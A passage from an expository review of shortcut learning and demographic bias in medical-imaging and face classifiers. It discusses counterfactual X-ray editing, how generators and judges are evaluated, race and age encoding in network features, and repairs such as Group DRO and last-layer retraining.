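and a network learns to predict the direction from the code to the noise, z₁ − z₀, given the mixture, the proportion t and the recorded attributes. To infer u for a real X-ray, RadCF starts from its code and follows the predicted directions to the noise in 200 small steps, using the patient's actual attributes. It then replaces AP with PA, or the reverse, and follows the directions back. A decoder turns the resulting code into an X-ray.

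Few hospitals have enough labelled images to train such a generator. Xing and colleagues therefore started with a model trained on 223,414 X-rays from Stanford and adapted it to the NIH collection. With only 5% of the NIH training images, the adapted model changed the view successfully 99.3% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a model trained on those images alone.

The equations also determine what else should change. Fluid around the lungs (an effusion) can make it hard to stand, so staff might have used the AP view if the patient had developed one. When Xing and colleagues included this link in their model and edited effusion in 1,500 X-rays, the view changed in 307 of them. They added the link by hand because the data alone could not establish it. To test for a shortcut, researchers try to change only the suspected cue, so they keep the other recorded attributes fixed.

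### Composition, reversibility and effectiveness

There is usually no true counterfactual image to compare an edit with. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) therefore turned three properties that hold in every structural causal model into tests of image generators:

- Composition: an edit that sets an attribute to the value it already has should change nothing.
- Reversibility: changing PA to AP and back again should restore the original image.
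- Effectiveness: an edit should give the attribute its new value. Researchers usually also check that the other attributes keep theirs.

To measure composition and reversibility, Xing and colleagues compared images using LPIPS, a distance based on the internal features of a pretrained image network, which is 0 for identical images. To measure effectiveness, they trained separate classifiers to identify each attribute in an image and used them to check the edits. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) describes effectiveness as usually the hardest of the three to measure without bias, because these classifiers also make mistakes.

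| RadCF edit | Judge reads the new value | Effusion reading unchanged | Composition error | Reversibility error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View | 99.6% | 72.6% | 0.017 | 0.116 |
| Sex | 96.4% | 80.7% | 0.017 | 0.073 |
| Age | Off by 9.4 years on average | 82.7% | 0.016 | 0.047 |
| Effusion | 65.9% | (target of the edit) | 0.017 | 0.039 |

A generator can score well on one test because it does badly on another. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a program that always returned the original image would have perfect composition and reversibility. Xing and colleagues found a similar case when they trained a type of generator from *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) on the same X-rays and used it to change patients' ages. Its reversibility error was 0.000 and the effusion reading stayed the same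 95.8% of the time, but the judge's estimate of age missed the target by 22.5 years on average. The generator preserved the rest of the image largely by failing to make the edit.

### Ten levels of bias

To test whether edited X-rays can expose a shortcut, Xing and colleagues varied how strongly the view predicted effusion in the training data. They drew ten training sets of about 5,000 to 5,900 images from the NIH collection, raising the share of effusion cases with a PA view from roughly half to 95% across the sets. In the most skewed set, 81.0% of PA images showed an effusion, compared with 0.6% of AP images. They trained effusion classifiers on each set, using five different splits of the patients, then used RadCF to change the view of every test image.

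Changing the view altered 11% of the classifiers' predictions at the lowest level of bias and 47% at the highest. The rate rose fairly steadily in between, and its rank correlation with bias was 0.94. On real images, the AUC stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 at all ten levels.

Xing and colleagues' AUC fell as the bias increased, so their conclusion that the edits detect a shortcut that ordinary accuracy misses is only partly right. An AUC near 0.72 also suggests that the real test images had much less of the correlation than the most biased training set, although they describe the test sets as biased too. Ranking patients by view alone would score about 0.96 on data as skewed as that training set. On a test set from the same skewed source, a classifier using the shortcut would probably have scored very well, as the pneumonia networks did at their own hospitals. The edits would be most useful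 in that situation, but this experiment doesn't seem to cover it. A hospital with one classifier would still learn more from the 47% than from an AUC of 0.72, which could just mean that effusion is hard to see.

As a control, the researchers also flipped each original image left to right, shifted it slightly or altered its colours, and recorded how often the predictions changed. This rate stayed flat as the bias increased, so the biased classifiers had not become more sensitive to alterations in general.

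But the control images never passed through RadCF, so if it blurs fine detail or leaves faint traces, those faults appear only in the edited X-rays. A better baseline edit would regenerate each X-ray with its view unchanged. Even that might change too little, since a view edit redraws much more of the image. Changing the patient's age or sex would be a closer match. Similarly, a baseline paraphrase has to alter about as many words as the edit it is compared with.

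### What could explain the 11%?

Some of the 11% may be real reliance on the view, because even the least biased training set had some bias. Effusion appeared in 17.9% of its PA images and 9.9% of its AP images, so the odds of effusion were about twice as high with a PA view.

Generator error could also explain all of it. The judge's effusion reading changed after 27% of view edits, more than twice the 11%. If RadCF sometimes adds or removes signs of fluid when it changes the view, a good classifier should change its answer.

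The 27% is a rough guide at best. To stop the judge from using the view as a shortcut, Xing and colleagues trained one effusion judge on PA images and another on AP images. Each edited X-ray went to the judge for its new view, so some changed readings may reflect disagreement between two imperfect classifiers (AUCs of 0.86 and 0.81). The 27% also seems to come from a RadCF model trained only on NIH images, whereas the audit used the one adapted from Stanford data. When a view edit was made and then reversed, the adapted model came closer to the original image (an error of 0.051 rather than 0.104), so it may also have preserved signs of effusion better.

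The rise to 47% is stronger evidence than either number alone, because the same generator edited the images at every level of bias and its mistakes did not depend on which classifier was tested. The classifiers trained on more biased data therefore almost certainly relied more on *something* that the view edit changed. One kind of mistake might even have hidden some of this reliance. If RadCF had learned that AP patients tend to have more fluid, it might add fluid when changing PA to AP, which would give conflicting cues to a classifier that associated effusion with PA images.

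Editing the view may also change other features that a classifier uses. In a separate collection from Brazil, with labels for support devices such as tubes, the device reading stayed the same after only 66.8% of view edits, compared with between 73% and 79% of edits to age, sex and effusion. A classifier that used devices as a cue could therefore respond to a view edit without using the geometry of the image.

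Unobserved confounding can cause the same confusion. RadCF's equations assume that nothing outside the recorded attributes affects both the view and the rest of the image. Severity of illness probably affects both, since staff use the AP view for people who can't stand and severe illness has visible signs. If nobody recorded severity, the generator may learn those signs as features of AP images and add them when it changes PA to AP. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that images and labels alone can't rule this out. They call RadCF's output counterfactual relative to the fitted model, which may differ from what would have happened to the patient.

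They tested one consequence of the assumption, that u should contain no information about the view. In a version of RadCF, a simple classifier trained on the inferred u still recovered the view with an AUC of 0.967. The AUC for effusion was 0.571, close to guessing. The inference step had therefore separated the patient information in u from the disease fairly well, but not from the view.

### Does the judge share the bias?

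Training a separate effusion judge for each view removes one shared shortcut but leaves others, because the judges learned from the same hospital's images and labels as the classifiers. Xing and colleagues therefore rescored their effusion edits with six publicly available models. The generators ranked in nearly the same order of success under all six, but the share of images in which RadCF appeared to have changed the effusion ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%, compared with 65.9% under the researchers' own judge. A generator's measured success rate therefore depends heavily on which model is used as the judge.

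The problem is worse if the generator was trained against a judge. The older type of generator in the comparison had extra training that rewarded it when a set of classifiers gave its images the intended label. Xing and colleagues' judge found the intended effusion status in 99.1% of this generator's edited images, but the six outside models found it in only 62.7% to 76.6%. Without the extra training, the generator's success rate was much lower. Some of the apparent improvement probably came from details that changed the classifiers' labels without looking like disease.

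### Training on edited images

Counterfactual images can also serve as training data. Xing and colleagues doubled a skewed training set by adding a copy of each X-ray with the opposite view and the same effusion label, so that the view no longer predicted the label. They compared this with duplicating the rare combinations of view and effusion, and with ordinary alterations such as cropping and rotation. These are the results at the strongest level of bias:

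| Training method | Predictions changed by a view edit | AUC on real images | Difference in AUC between views |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 59.3% | 0.703 | 0.084 |
| Duplicating rare combinations | 46.8% | 0.734 | 0.030 |
| Cropping, rotation and similar | 65.5% | 0.714 | 0.036 |
| Adding view-edited X-rays | 11.5% | 0.712 | 0.071 |

The untreated rate here is 59.3%, compared with 47% in the earlier audit at the same level of bias. At the lowest level, it is 7.0%, compared with 11% in the earlier audit. The rate at the strongest bias also had a standard deviation of 19.7 percentage points across the five splits, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

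The fall to 11.5% is too large for that variation to explain. But on real images, adding the edited X-rays barely improved the AUC, and duplicating rare combinations did slightly better on both real-image measures. The differences in AUC are small compared with the variation between splits. Perhaps the classifier stopped using the view but had too few cases to learn the signs of fluid well, since the training set had only 695 images with an effusion. Or it may have learned to give consistent answers specifically on RadCF's images. To guard against this, the researchers used one version of RadCF for training and another for auditing, but both versions had learned from NIH images and may make similar mistakes.

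*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't require anyone to name a suspected attribute in advance. A generator edits an image until the classifier changes its answer, and a person acting as the "teacher" decides whether the feature that defines the class has really changed. If an attempt to make a blond woman "not blond" produces a blond man, the classifier has been using sex as a cue for hair colour. That image is then added to the training data with the label "blond", and the classifier is retrained. The method did better than the alternatives the researchers tried on five datasets. Because people can't review thousands of images, the researchers used another model as the teacher in large experiments, ideally one trained on data without the spurious correlation.

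### Edited faces

Tests on faces preceded the work on X-rays and usually use a simpler editing method. Researchers start with a generator that turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic face. They look for a direction in the space of codes along which one attribute changes. Because the faces are synthetic, researchers don't need to infer the code for a real person's face.

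Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, used this approach to audit a classifier that decided whether a person was smiling. For each attribute, they took the codes of 800 CelebA images with it and 800 without it, and found the boundary that best separated most of these codes. The direction at right angles to the boundary, d, became the edit. They measured the classifier's sensitivity as

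average of f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z)),

where z is a code, G the generator and f the classifier's score for "smiling". Several attributes that should be irrelevant, including makeup and age, affected the score while the mouth looked nearly the same.

Denton and colleagues explain that when an edit greatly changes the classifier's output, the classifier may be responding to the edited attribute or to something else that changed with it. Their edit for heavy makeup sometimes also removed a beard or changed the hair, because these traits are correlated in CelebA. The generator had learned spurious correlations from the same photographs as the classifier. The researchers relied only on their own inspection of the images to conclude that the smiles stayed the same.

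In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) adjusted the directions so that changing one attribute had less effect on the others. Before the adjustment, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. They then generated 1,000 sets of eight matched faces, each set covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated each attribute of each face. The researchers used these ratings, rather than the generator's settings, as the correct labels, and discarded faces that looked fake or ambiguous.

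They used the faces to test two gender classifiers they had trained. On photographs of parliamentarians like those in Gender Shades, both classifiers made most of their errors on darker-skinned women, as the commercial programs had. On the matched faces, skin tone had a negligible effect on errors, which depended on hair length, age, facial hair, makeup and gender. The classifiers made more errors on women with short hair than on women with longer hair.

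Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to hair length. Very few of the lighter-skinned women in the parliamentary photographs had short hair, so a classifier that treated short hair as a sign of a man would make more errors on darker-skinned women. The remedy would then be to train on more short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin tone, instead of just adding darker-skinned women.

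This is a plausible account of those two classifiers, but it doesn't overturn the earlier finding. Darker-skinned women in the photographs did get more wrong answers, whatever the cause, just as older patients got more false alarms from the portable X-ray rule. The matched faces also had a flaw that could hide an effect of skin tone. When the generator turned a darker-skinned man into a woman, it tended to add earrings. These would have made darker-skinned women easier to classify, and the analysis could not adjust for them because nobody had rated them. Similarly, lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, which may explain why long hair caused no extra errors for men. The four researchers reported both problems. All had ties to Amazon, whose program had done badly in the follow-up to Gender Shades, but they did not test any commercial system.

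### Newer tests on synthetic faces

Experiments of this kind can also find differences between groups. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, tested three programs that decide whether two photographs show the same person. They generated 600 faces in three races and two genders, varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of each, and had nine people judge every pair. All three programs made the fewest errors on white faces.

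A generator that made Black or East Asian faces look too much alike could have produced this result. The human ratings are evidence against that explanation, because people rated the pairs about equally similar in every group. But people tend to recognise faces from their own group better, so the ratings are weaker evidence if most raters belonged to one group. The researchers did not control where their raters came from.

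*Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) found that newer image generators still introduce stereotypes when used to change a protected attribute, for instance by also altering clothing, pose or setting. It reduces the problem by restricting each edit to part of the image. This approach suits edits to hair or glasses better than changes to the view of an X-ray, which affect the whole image.

Another approach is to generate many edits and reject the bad ones. In *CounterFace*, Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2024) made 144,000 candidate pairs of faces, covering 20 attributes and eight demographic groups, and used other models to select up to 75 good pairs for each combination of attribute and group. Of the 26,733 pairs that looked natural and showed the intended change, more than half also changed in another of the checked attributes, leaving 11,821.

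In a survey, a majority of raters agreed with the automatic checks on only 63% of the pairs the checks had accepted, although at least one rater agreed on 84%. For skin tone in East Asian women, the checking model's judgments matched people's 46.7% of the time. Ramesh and colleagues did not use a face recognition program to confirm that each pair showed the same person, because it would have favoured faces that such programs already recognise.

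Adding sunglasses caused Amazon's program to reject 24% of matching pairs for East Asian men and 29% for East Asian women, but at most 4% in any other group. With about 75 pairs per group, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the generator could have drawn larger or darker sunglasses on some faces than on others, and checking only that sunglasses are present would not detect the difference.

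## If a model can detect age or race, does it use them?

Neural networks can predict a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally can't do. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. On chest X-rays the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, even at hospitals that had supplied no training data. It reached 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

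The researchers tried to find out how the networks predicted race from X-rays. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. The networks still beat chance on images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels, and they usually did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole. After one kind of filtering, they remained accurate even though the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize the images as X-rays. A network trained on data with the same mix of diseases in every race had an AUC of only 0.75, which suggests that disease might matter more than the other results imply, though balancing the data may also have left the network with fewer examples.

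Later research has found some of the cues that allow models to predict race. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, predicted race from the number of pixels at each shade of grey, without using the pixels' positions. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that the settings used to take and process an image also affect the prediction, partly because of biases in the original hospital data. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes most of the networks' success to non-biological differences.

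Race was much harder to predict from heart ultrasound. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks at one hospital and tested them at another, where the AUC was 0.85 for sex but only 0.63 to 0.71 for race. When they varied how strongly race was correlated with sex or age in the training data, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. When nearly all the White patients were men and nearly all the others were women, a network could predict race by detecting sex alone. A high AUC for race therefore need not mean that a network has found anything specific to race, although this doesn't explain the chest X-ray results, where the known factors predicted race poorly.

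Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict race, but did not test whether a network trained to diagnose disease relies on it. Their experiments therefore don't support their conclusion that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes for different racial groups.

### Reading an attribute from frozen features

A network's last layer, the output layer, combines the features computed by the earlier layers into a prediction. To test whether these features encode an attribute such as age or race, researchers freeze the earlier layers of a trained network so that the features no longer change. They then replace the output layer with a new one and train it to predict the attribute. If it succeeds on held-out patients, the features encode the attribute.

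By this measure, encoding is very common. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) tested RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays, on CheXpert, a large X-ray collection from Stanford. The AUC was 0.90 for age, 0.78 for race and 1.00 for sex. Cajas and colleagues detected all three attributes in each of the seven networks they tested on CheXpert, although at most half of their more reliable detection methods agreed.

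A small example shows why this is not evidence of reliance. Let d be +1 for diseased patients and −1 for healthy ones, and let a be +1 for older patients and −1 for younger ones. Suppose the network has two features,

x₁ = (d + a)/2 and x₂ = (d − a)/2.

An output layer that computes x₁ + x₂ gets d exactly, whatever the patient's age. A new output layer that computes x₁ − x₂ gets the age a exactly. The network therefore encodes age perfectly but doesn't use it. If the original output layer had computed 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, its score would have been d + 0.5a, which depends on age. The encoding test gives the same result for both networks, because it replaces the output layer, the only layer in which they differ.

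Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, applied the test to four sets of frozen features. These are the AUCs for predicting race on CheXpert:

| How the network learned its features | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Diagnosing White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
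| Classifying everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| No training (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network was not trained on X-rays, so it can't have learned race as a cue for disease. Its features predicted race as accurately as the diagnostic networks' features did. Even random features preserved some information about race. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a model must encode race to use it, but can encode race without using it.

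The researchers also looked for signs that a diagnostic network used race. In a network trained to predict disease, race and sex together, the features that best separated the races were largely distinct from those that best separated diseased from healthy patients. The ordinary diagnostic network showed no obvious pattern by race either, except that it detected effusion in 71% of Black patients who had it, compared with 77% of White patients. They found no strong evidence that the network used race, but they warn that their visual checks could miss a weak effect.

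Treating a model's encoding of race as proof that it relies on race can make a remedy look better than it is. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cropped X-rays to the area around the lungs. At a second hospital, the AUC for race fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the AUC for diagnosis barely changed. They present this as a reduction in racial shortcut learning, but it only shows that the model encoded race less strongly. The average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 at that hospital, but rose from 0.033 to 0.035 at the hospital that supplied the training data.

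### Turning the encoding up and down

If a network uses age as a shortcut, changing how strongly it encodes age should change how unfair it is. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) tested this on networks that detect effusion in the NIH chest X-rays.

They gave each network a second output, which predicted the patient's age from the same features as the diagnosis. During training, the features changed in the direction that lowered

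diagnosis loss + λ × age loss.

At λ = 0, the age output has no influence on the features, so this is an ordinary diagnostic network. A positive λ encourages the network to learn features that reveal age. A negative λ reverses the gradient from the age output, which pushes the network towards features that hide age. The researchers trained 125 networks, using 25 values of λ and five random starting points for each.

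Next, they froze each network and trained a new output layer to predict age. They measured how strongly each network encoded age by this layer's average error in years, so a larger error means weaker encoding. Always guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4. The ordinary effusion networks averaged 11.9, so they encoded age fairly weakly.

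To measure unfairness, Brown and colleagues fitted two logistic curves for each network, one for patients with effusion and one for patients without it, showing how the chance of a positive prediction changed with age. The separation is the average steepness of the two curves, ignoring sign. It is zero if neither error rate rises or falls steadily with age. A separation of s changes the odds of a positive prediction by a factor of e^(10s) per decade of age, so 0.01 corresponds to about 10.5% and 0.02 to about 22%. The ordinary networks for effusion and two other labels had separations between 0.01 and 0.02.

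Finally, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between age error and separation, leaving out networks whose AUC was below 0.8. If networks use age as a shortcut, those with a larger age error should be fairer, so the correlation should be negative.

They repeated the experiment on two altered training sets. For one, they preferentially removed older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, which widened the age gap between the two groups. For the other, they removed patients until the ages roughly matched.

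| Training data | Average age gap, with and without effusion | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Skewed by age | 11.2 years | −0.668 | Below 0.001 |
| Balanced by age | Close to zero | 0.116 | 0.22 |

The correlation was strongest where the researchers had made age most useful for predicting the label, and it was not significant where they had removed that usefulness. This is good evidence that the method detects a strong shortcut.

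The same experiment shows that encoding reveals little by itself. Brown and colleagues compared networks that encoded age about equally, predicting it with errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years, but were trained on either the skewed or the balanced data. The average separation was 0.0384 (47% per decade) for the skewed data and 0.0016 (1.6% per decade) for the balanced data. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) found larger error-rate gaps in models with stronger encoding. The two findings are compatible because encoding and error-rate gaps can rise together among models trained on similarly skewed data.

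Brown and colleagues also tested for a racial shortcut in networks that detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in Black and White patients. Here they measured encoding by the AUC for predicting race, which is higher when a network encodes more racial information, so a shortcut should produce a positive correlation between encoding and unfairness. The correlation was 0.469 (p < 0.001). Some of the altered networks were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate, so the extra racial information did not help with the diagnosis.

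### Unfair, but perhaps not because of a shortcut

The acne results were different. In a collection of skin photographs, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients. The network encoded age strongly and often missed acne in older people, and its separation corresponded to a difference of up to 53% per decade. But varying how strongly it encoded age made no significant difference to fairness (the correlation between age error and separation was −0.177, p = 0.075).

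Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes. Acne may look different in older people, the training data may contain too few examples of it, or the labels may be less reliable. Hiding age from the network might not fix any of these problems.

However, the evidence against a shortcut is weak. The correlation has the sign that a shortcut would produce, and it is close to the −0.224 that counted as a detection for effusion. The p-value implies that the analysis included about 100 networks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.36 to 0.02. With that many networks, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.28 in magnitude, and a lower chance of detecting a weaker one.

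A null result can also arise because λ didn't change the encoding enough, or because some groups had too few patients to measure error rates precisely. Separation measures only steady rises and falls with age, so it would also miss a network that made most of its errors on the youngest and oldest patients. A significant result shows that a way of training tends to produce a shortcut, but not how strong the shortcut is or how much a particular network relies on it. The method requires knowing every patient's attribute and retraining the network many times, which rules out most outside audits of a finished product.

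Error rates can differ by race even when a classifier uses features that were never trained on images. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers at each of two hospitals. False positive rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 of them at one hospital and 54 at the other. The researchers found the same pattern with a network whose weights were random. The classifier trained on top of these random features could still have relied on race, since Glocker and colleagues found that such features carry some racial information.

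### When age really does predict disease

Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. They chose this definition because the usual assumption, that any use of the attribute is a mistake, doesn't suit diseases such as breast cancer, which is far more common in women. Under the definition used in earlier sections, a rule based on age is a shortcut only if it fails when the link between age and disease changes, whereas under theirs it can be a shortcut even if the link is real and stable.

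The definition leaves the user to decide what counts as a considerable improvement. Suppose that 40% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have a disease, that the groups are the same size, and that a sign in the image is right 80% of the time for everyone. A classifier that uses only the sign is 80% accurate. The most accurate classifier also uses age. It follows the sign for older patients but classifies every younger patient as healthy, because even a younger patient with the sign has only a 31% chance of having the disease. It is 80% accurate for older patients and 90% for younger ones, or 85% overall.

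Using age raises accuracy by five percentage points. Among 1,000 younger patients, it prevents 180 false alarms, but the classifier misses all 100 people with the disease, including 80 whom the sign would have identified. A hospital short of specialists and a young patient with the disease could reasonably disagree about whether the gain is considerable, and we can't tell from the calculation which of them is right. Brown and colleagues, who describe their own minimum AUC of 0.8 as arbitrary, recommend consulting subject experts and patient groups about the choice of fairness measure. The same people should have a say in how much accuracy would justify a gap, preferably before seeing the results.

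A model can also give a real link too much weight. Brown and colleagues compare this to stereotyping, because the model relies on the attribute over more direct evidence of disease. Men with breast cancer and dark-skinned people with melanoma are especially at risk from this error. The researchers suggest a stricter standard for race. They regard it as a social construct, so any use of it is likely to be a shortcut when it has no known link to the disease.

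### Testing a network without retraining it

Some newer tests leave the network's features unchanged. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap*, starts from a problem with removing an attribute from the features to see whether the network's diagnoses get worse. Ageing and glaucoma both change the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, so removing age may also remove real signs of glaucoma. A drop in accuracy would therefore not prove that the network used age as a shortcut.

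Sharma subtracts the average features of patients under 60 from those of patients aged 60 or over to get a direction in feature space that represents age. A similar calculation gives a direction for sex. Sharma then removes both directions from every image's features, retrains a simple classifier on what remains, and records how much the AUC falls. As a baseline, Sharma repeats this with the ages and sexes shuffled among the patients, because removing any two directions can lower the AUC.

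The procedure is then repeated on pairs of patients, one diseased and one healthy, of the same sex and no more than two years apart in age. In these pairs, age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis. If removing age and sex information still lowers the AUC, the signs of disease must overlap with those of age or sex.

Sharma tested six networks on retinal photographs and chest X-rays, in 12 combinations of network and task. Before matching, removing age and sex lowered the AUC in all 12, by 0.008 to 0.090. After matching, none of the remaining effects exceeded 0.005, the smallest effect the test can reliably detect. One retinal dataset had only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well as age. Sharma concludes that every drop came from a shortcut.

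Matching can lead to a network being labeled a shortcut learner when Brown and colleagues' definition would not call it one. Matching breaks the link between age and diagnosis whether that link comes from how the dataset was assembled or from the disease itself. In the dataset with 79 pairs, the healthy patients were younger because of how the researchers had chosen them, so "shortcut" is a fair description. But glaucoma also becomes more common with age in the general population, and a network that sensibly used this fact would get the same label.

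The test can also miss a real overlap. When Sharma planted an overlap in the features of a retinal network, removing age and sex lowered the AUC by 0.081 instead of 0.022. The matched test attributed only 0.004 of this drop to overlap, which is below its limit of 0.005. The test measured a stronger planted overlap as 0.007.

Auditors who have only a network's scores can check whether the scores rise with age among healthy patients. In one of Sharma's experiments, further training on a small glaucoma dataset nearly doubled this association without changing the AUC. A score that correctly reflected the higher risk of glaucoma at older ages would also rise with age among healthy patients, so Sharma's claim that a real link between age and disease cannot explain the association is too strong.

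Another approach is to generate a counterfactual X-ray, as if the patient were of a different race, and compare the network's predictions for the two images. *AI alignment in medical imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator to separate information about race from everything else in the image, then uses a statistical test to decide whether the predictions depend on race. On artificial data, the method flagged 96.1% of biased models but also 22.0% of fair ones. If 100 of 1,000 models were biased, it would flag about 96 of those and 198 of the 900 fair ones, so about two thirds of its warnings would be false. On real chest X-rays, it flagged about 15% of the least biased models. As with edits to an X-ray's view, the generator may also change signs of disease.

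## Does removing a shortcut make a classifier fair at other sites?

Developers who find a shortcut can change the training data, the loss or part of the network so that the classifier stops using it. They usually check the result on held-out images from the same hospital. Other hospitals may have different patients, machines and disease rates, so a classifier that treats groups equally at the original hospital may not do so elsewhere.

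### The main repairs

The simplest repair is to rebalance the data by discarding examples from the large cells, or repeating examples from the small ones, until every cell counts equally. In the earlier dataset of 1,000 X-rays, showing the network each of the 100 exceptions nine times would remove the correlation between the portable machine and disease.

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) changes the loss instead. Sagawa and colleagues applied it to neural networks in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. Training looks for the network weights θ that solve

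minimise over θ: the largest L_g(θ) over all cells g,

where L_g is the average loss in cell g. In the X-ray example, the average loss favours the portable rule, but the loss in the worst cell favours the lung sign.

The algorithm trains on every cell at once and gives more weight to cells whose loss has been high. Delzer and Bender describe also adding C/√n_g to each cell's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the cell and C is a constant. This gives more weight to small cells, where networks tend to do worse on new data. Sagawa and colleagues combined the method with a strong penalty on large network parameters and stopped training early to keep large networks from memorising the rare cells.

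Just Train Twice needs no attribute labels for the training images. Developers train a weak first classifier, then train a second one with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. If the first classifier had learned the portable rule, it would get exactly the 100 exceptions wrong. The first classifier has to be weak because one that had memorised the exceptions would make no mistakes on them. A drawback is that the method also gives extra weight to mislabelled images. Developers usually still need some attribute labels in the validation set, the held-out examples they use to choose between settings.

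Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, keeps the biased network's features and retrains only the output layer, using a small dataset with equally sized cells. According to Delzer and Bender, the method's inventors used a dataset one quarter the size of the original training data and did about as well as Group DRO.

If retraining only the output layer restores accuracy in the rare cells, the network must already have had features for the real sign but given them too little weight. Gradient starvation can therefore leave a feature underused without preventing the network from learning it. However, a network pretrained on ImageNet may have had these features before it was trained on the skewed data.

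In adversarial removal, a second network learns to predict the attribute from the main network's features, while the main network learns features that make those predictions fail. Brown and colleagues did much the same with their negative λ. One version, DANN, trains the main network to hide the attribute across all patients, and another, CDANN, trains it to do so among patients with the same label.

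In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) tried a repair that needs no attribute labels. They rotated chest X-rays by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them and applied a fisheye effect to make demographic features harder for the network to learn. Differences in error rate fell by 5.45% between racial groups, 13.94% between age groups and 22.22% between the sexes. Even the largest reduction would only shrink a 10-point gap to about 8 points.

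| Repair | What it changes | Attribute labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing | How much each cell counts | All training images |
| Group DRO | The loss | All training and validation images |
| Just Train Twice | The weight of examples that a first classifier got wrong | Usually validation images only |
| Last-layer retraining | The output layer | A small balanced set |
| Adversarial removal | The features | All training images |
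| Random distortion | The images | None |

### Eight images in a rare cell

Earlier tests of Group DRO and last-layer retraining often had hundreds of training examples for the rare combinations of label and cue. Delzer and Bender tested these methods on scarce data, which are common in medicine. They made two versions of each of four image datasets, and each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images. In one version, the cue matched the label in 98% of images in both classes, and in the other it did so in only one class. Each rare combination had eight training images and two validation images. A ninth, less skewed dataset showed ovarian follicles, whose size is a misleading cue to their stage of growth.

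For each dataset they trained one biased network and applied five repairs to it. Two of these, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, look for a direction in the network's features that represents the cue. P-ClArC removes that direction from the features, and RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it. CFKD is the method described earlier in which a teacher labels counterfactual images. These are the results averaged over the nine datasets, using correct attribute labels for the methods that need them:

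| Repair | Average accuracy over the four cells | Worst-group accuracy | Datasets where its average was highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% | – |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% | 1 |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 0 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 0 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 2 |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | 6 |

CFKD did best overall, but its teacher was a network trained on a balanced version of the data, which the other methods were not given, and Bender is one of its inventors. It had the highest worst-group accuracy on only four of the nine datasets. On one version of a tissue-image dataset, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

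Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender had no images to spare and retrained the layer on 32 of the original training images. The network usually classified all of these correctly already, so the loss was close to zero and the layer barely changed. On the follicles, with 93 images per cell, average accuracy over the cells rose from 72.5% to 82.7%. The networks had also started from random weights, with no pretrained features. These results are therefore better evidence that the method needs fresh data than evidence about whether biased networks usually learn the real sign.

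The researchers also tried to get the attribute labels automatically, using SpRAy to group images with similar attribution maps. SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and a person usually had to sort the clusters by hand first. In photographs with a watermark that was fainter or bolder depending on the label, SpRAy put 30 images in one rare cell, but only 20% of them belonged there. In the hair-colour task, it often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender.

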